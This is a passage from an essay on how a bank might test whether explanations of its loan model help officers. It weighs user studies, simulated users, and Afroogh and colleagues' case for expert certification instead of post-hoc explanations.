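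The bank also can't assume that experts will see through a bad explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that explained its advice lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The study also shows that researchers can recruit hundreds of experts.

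Simulated users would be cheaper than either. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker, for example, can show whether the information could improve a decision at all. It can't replace people in this evaluation, because it would ignore an empty explanation, and the bank wants to know whether officers would too. A language model might reproduce people's tendency to accept fluent text, but the bank would have to compare it with real officers to find out, and a match on one kind of explanation might not hold for another.

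### Whether to explain at all

A reader of Hullman's post objected to judging explanations only by whether they improve decisions. Suppose an AI adviser tells a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol in protest. If decisions are scored only by regret, the explanation has made theirs worse, but they would surely still want it. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly.

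Afroogh and colleagues have a more basic objection. They think researchers should stop explaining complex models to users after the fact, and that qualified experts should instead verify the models' outputs and certify their performance. They compare such models to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. They don't object to models that people can read directly, or to developers using explanation tools to find faults.

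Part of their case is that if an explanation matches the model completely, the model was readable all along and didn't need explaining, and if it doesn't, people need a further explanation of how the two differ, and so on without end. This argument treats faithfulness as all or nothing. The explanation "We would have approved the loan if your income had been £45,000" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can still be true, and the bank can check it by running the model again with the higher income.

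They also reject the compromise of having experts approve explanations, because an expert's approval of an unfaithful explanation only makes the misinformation more credible. This is a good reason to test faithfulness by computation before showing anyone an explanation, but it doesn't justify giving up on explanations that pass.

Their practical argument is stronger. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people did best when they saw the AI's answer with a statement of the AI's accuracy. They did worse with any of the heatmaps or examples. Guo and colleagues found that this statement also left a smaller discrimination loss than heatmaps did. A bank that wants better decisions should therefore include in its test a group that sees the model's track record instead of explanations, and shouldn't buy the explanation tool if that group does just as well.

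But verification by experts needs testing too. The clinicians who failed to notice the biased AI were qualified experts checking its advice, so the bank would need to test its own experts on known errors, with a control group, to find out whether they catch more. Certification also can't replace every use of an explanation, since knowing that the bank's model is right 75% of the time doesn't help a refused applicant decide whether to ask for a shorter loan.
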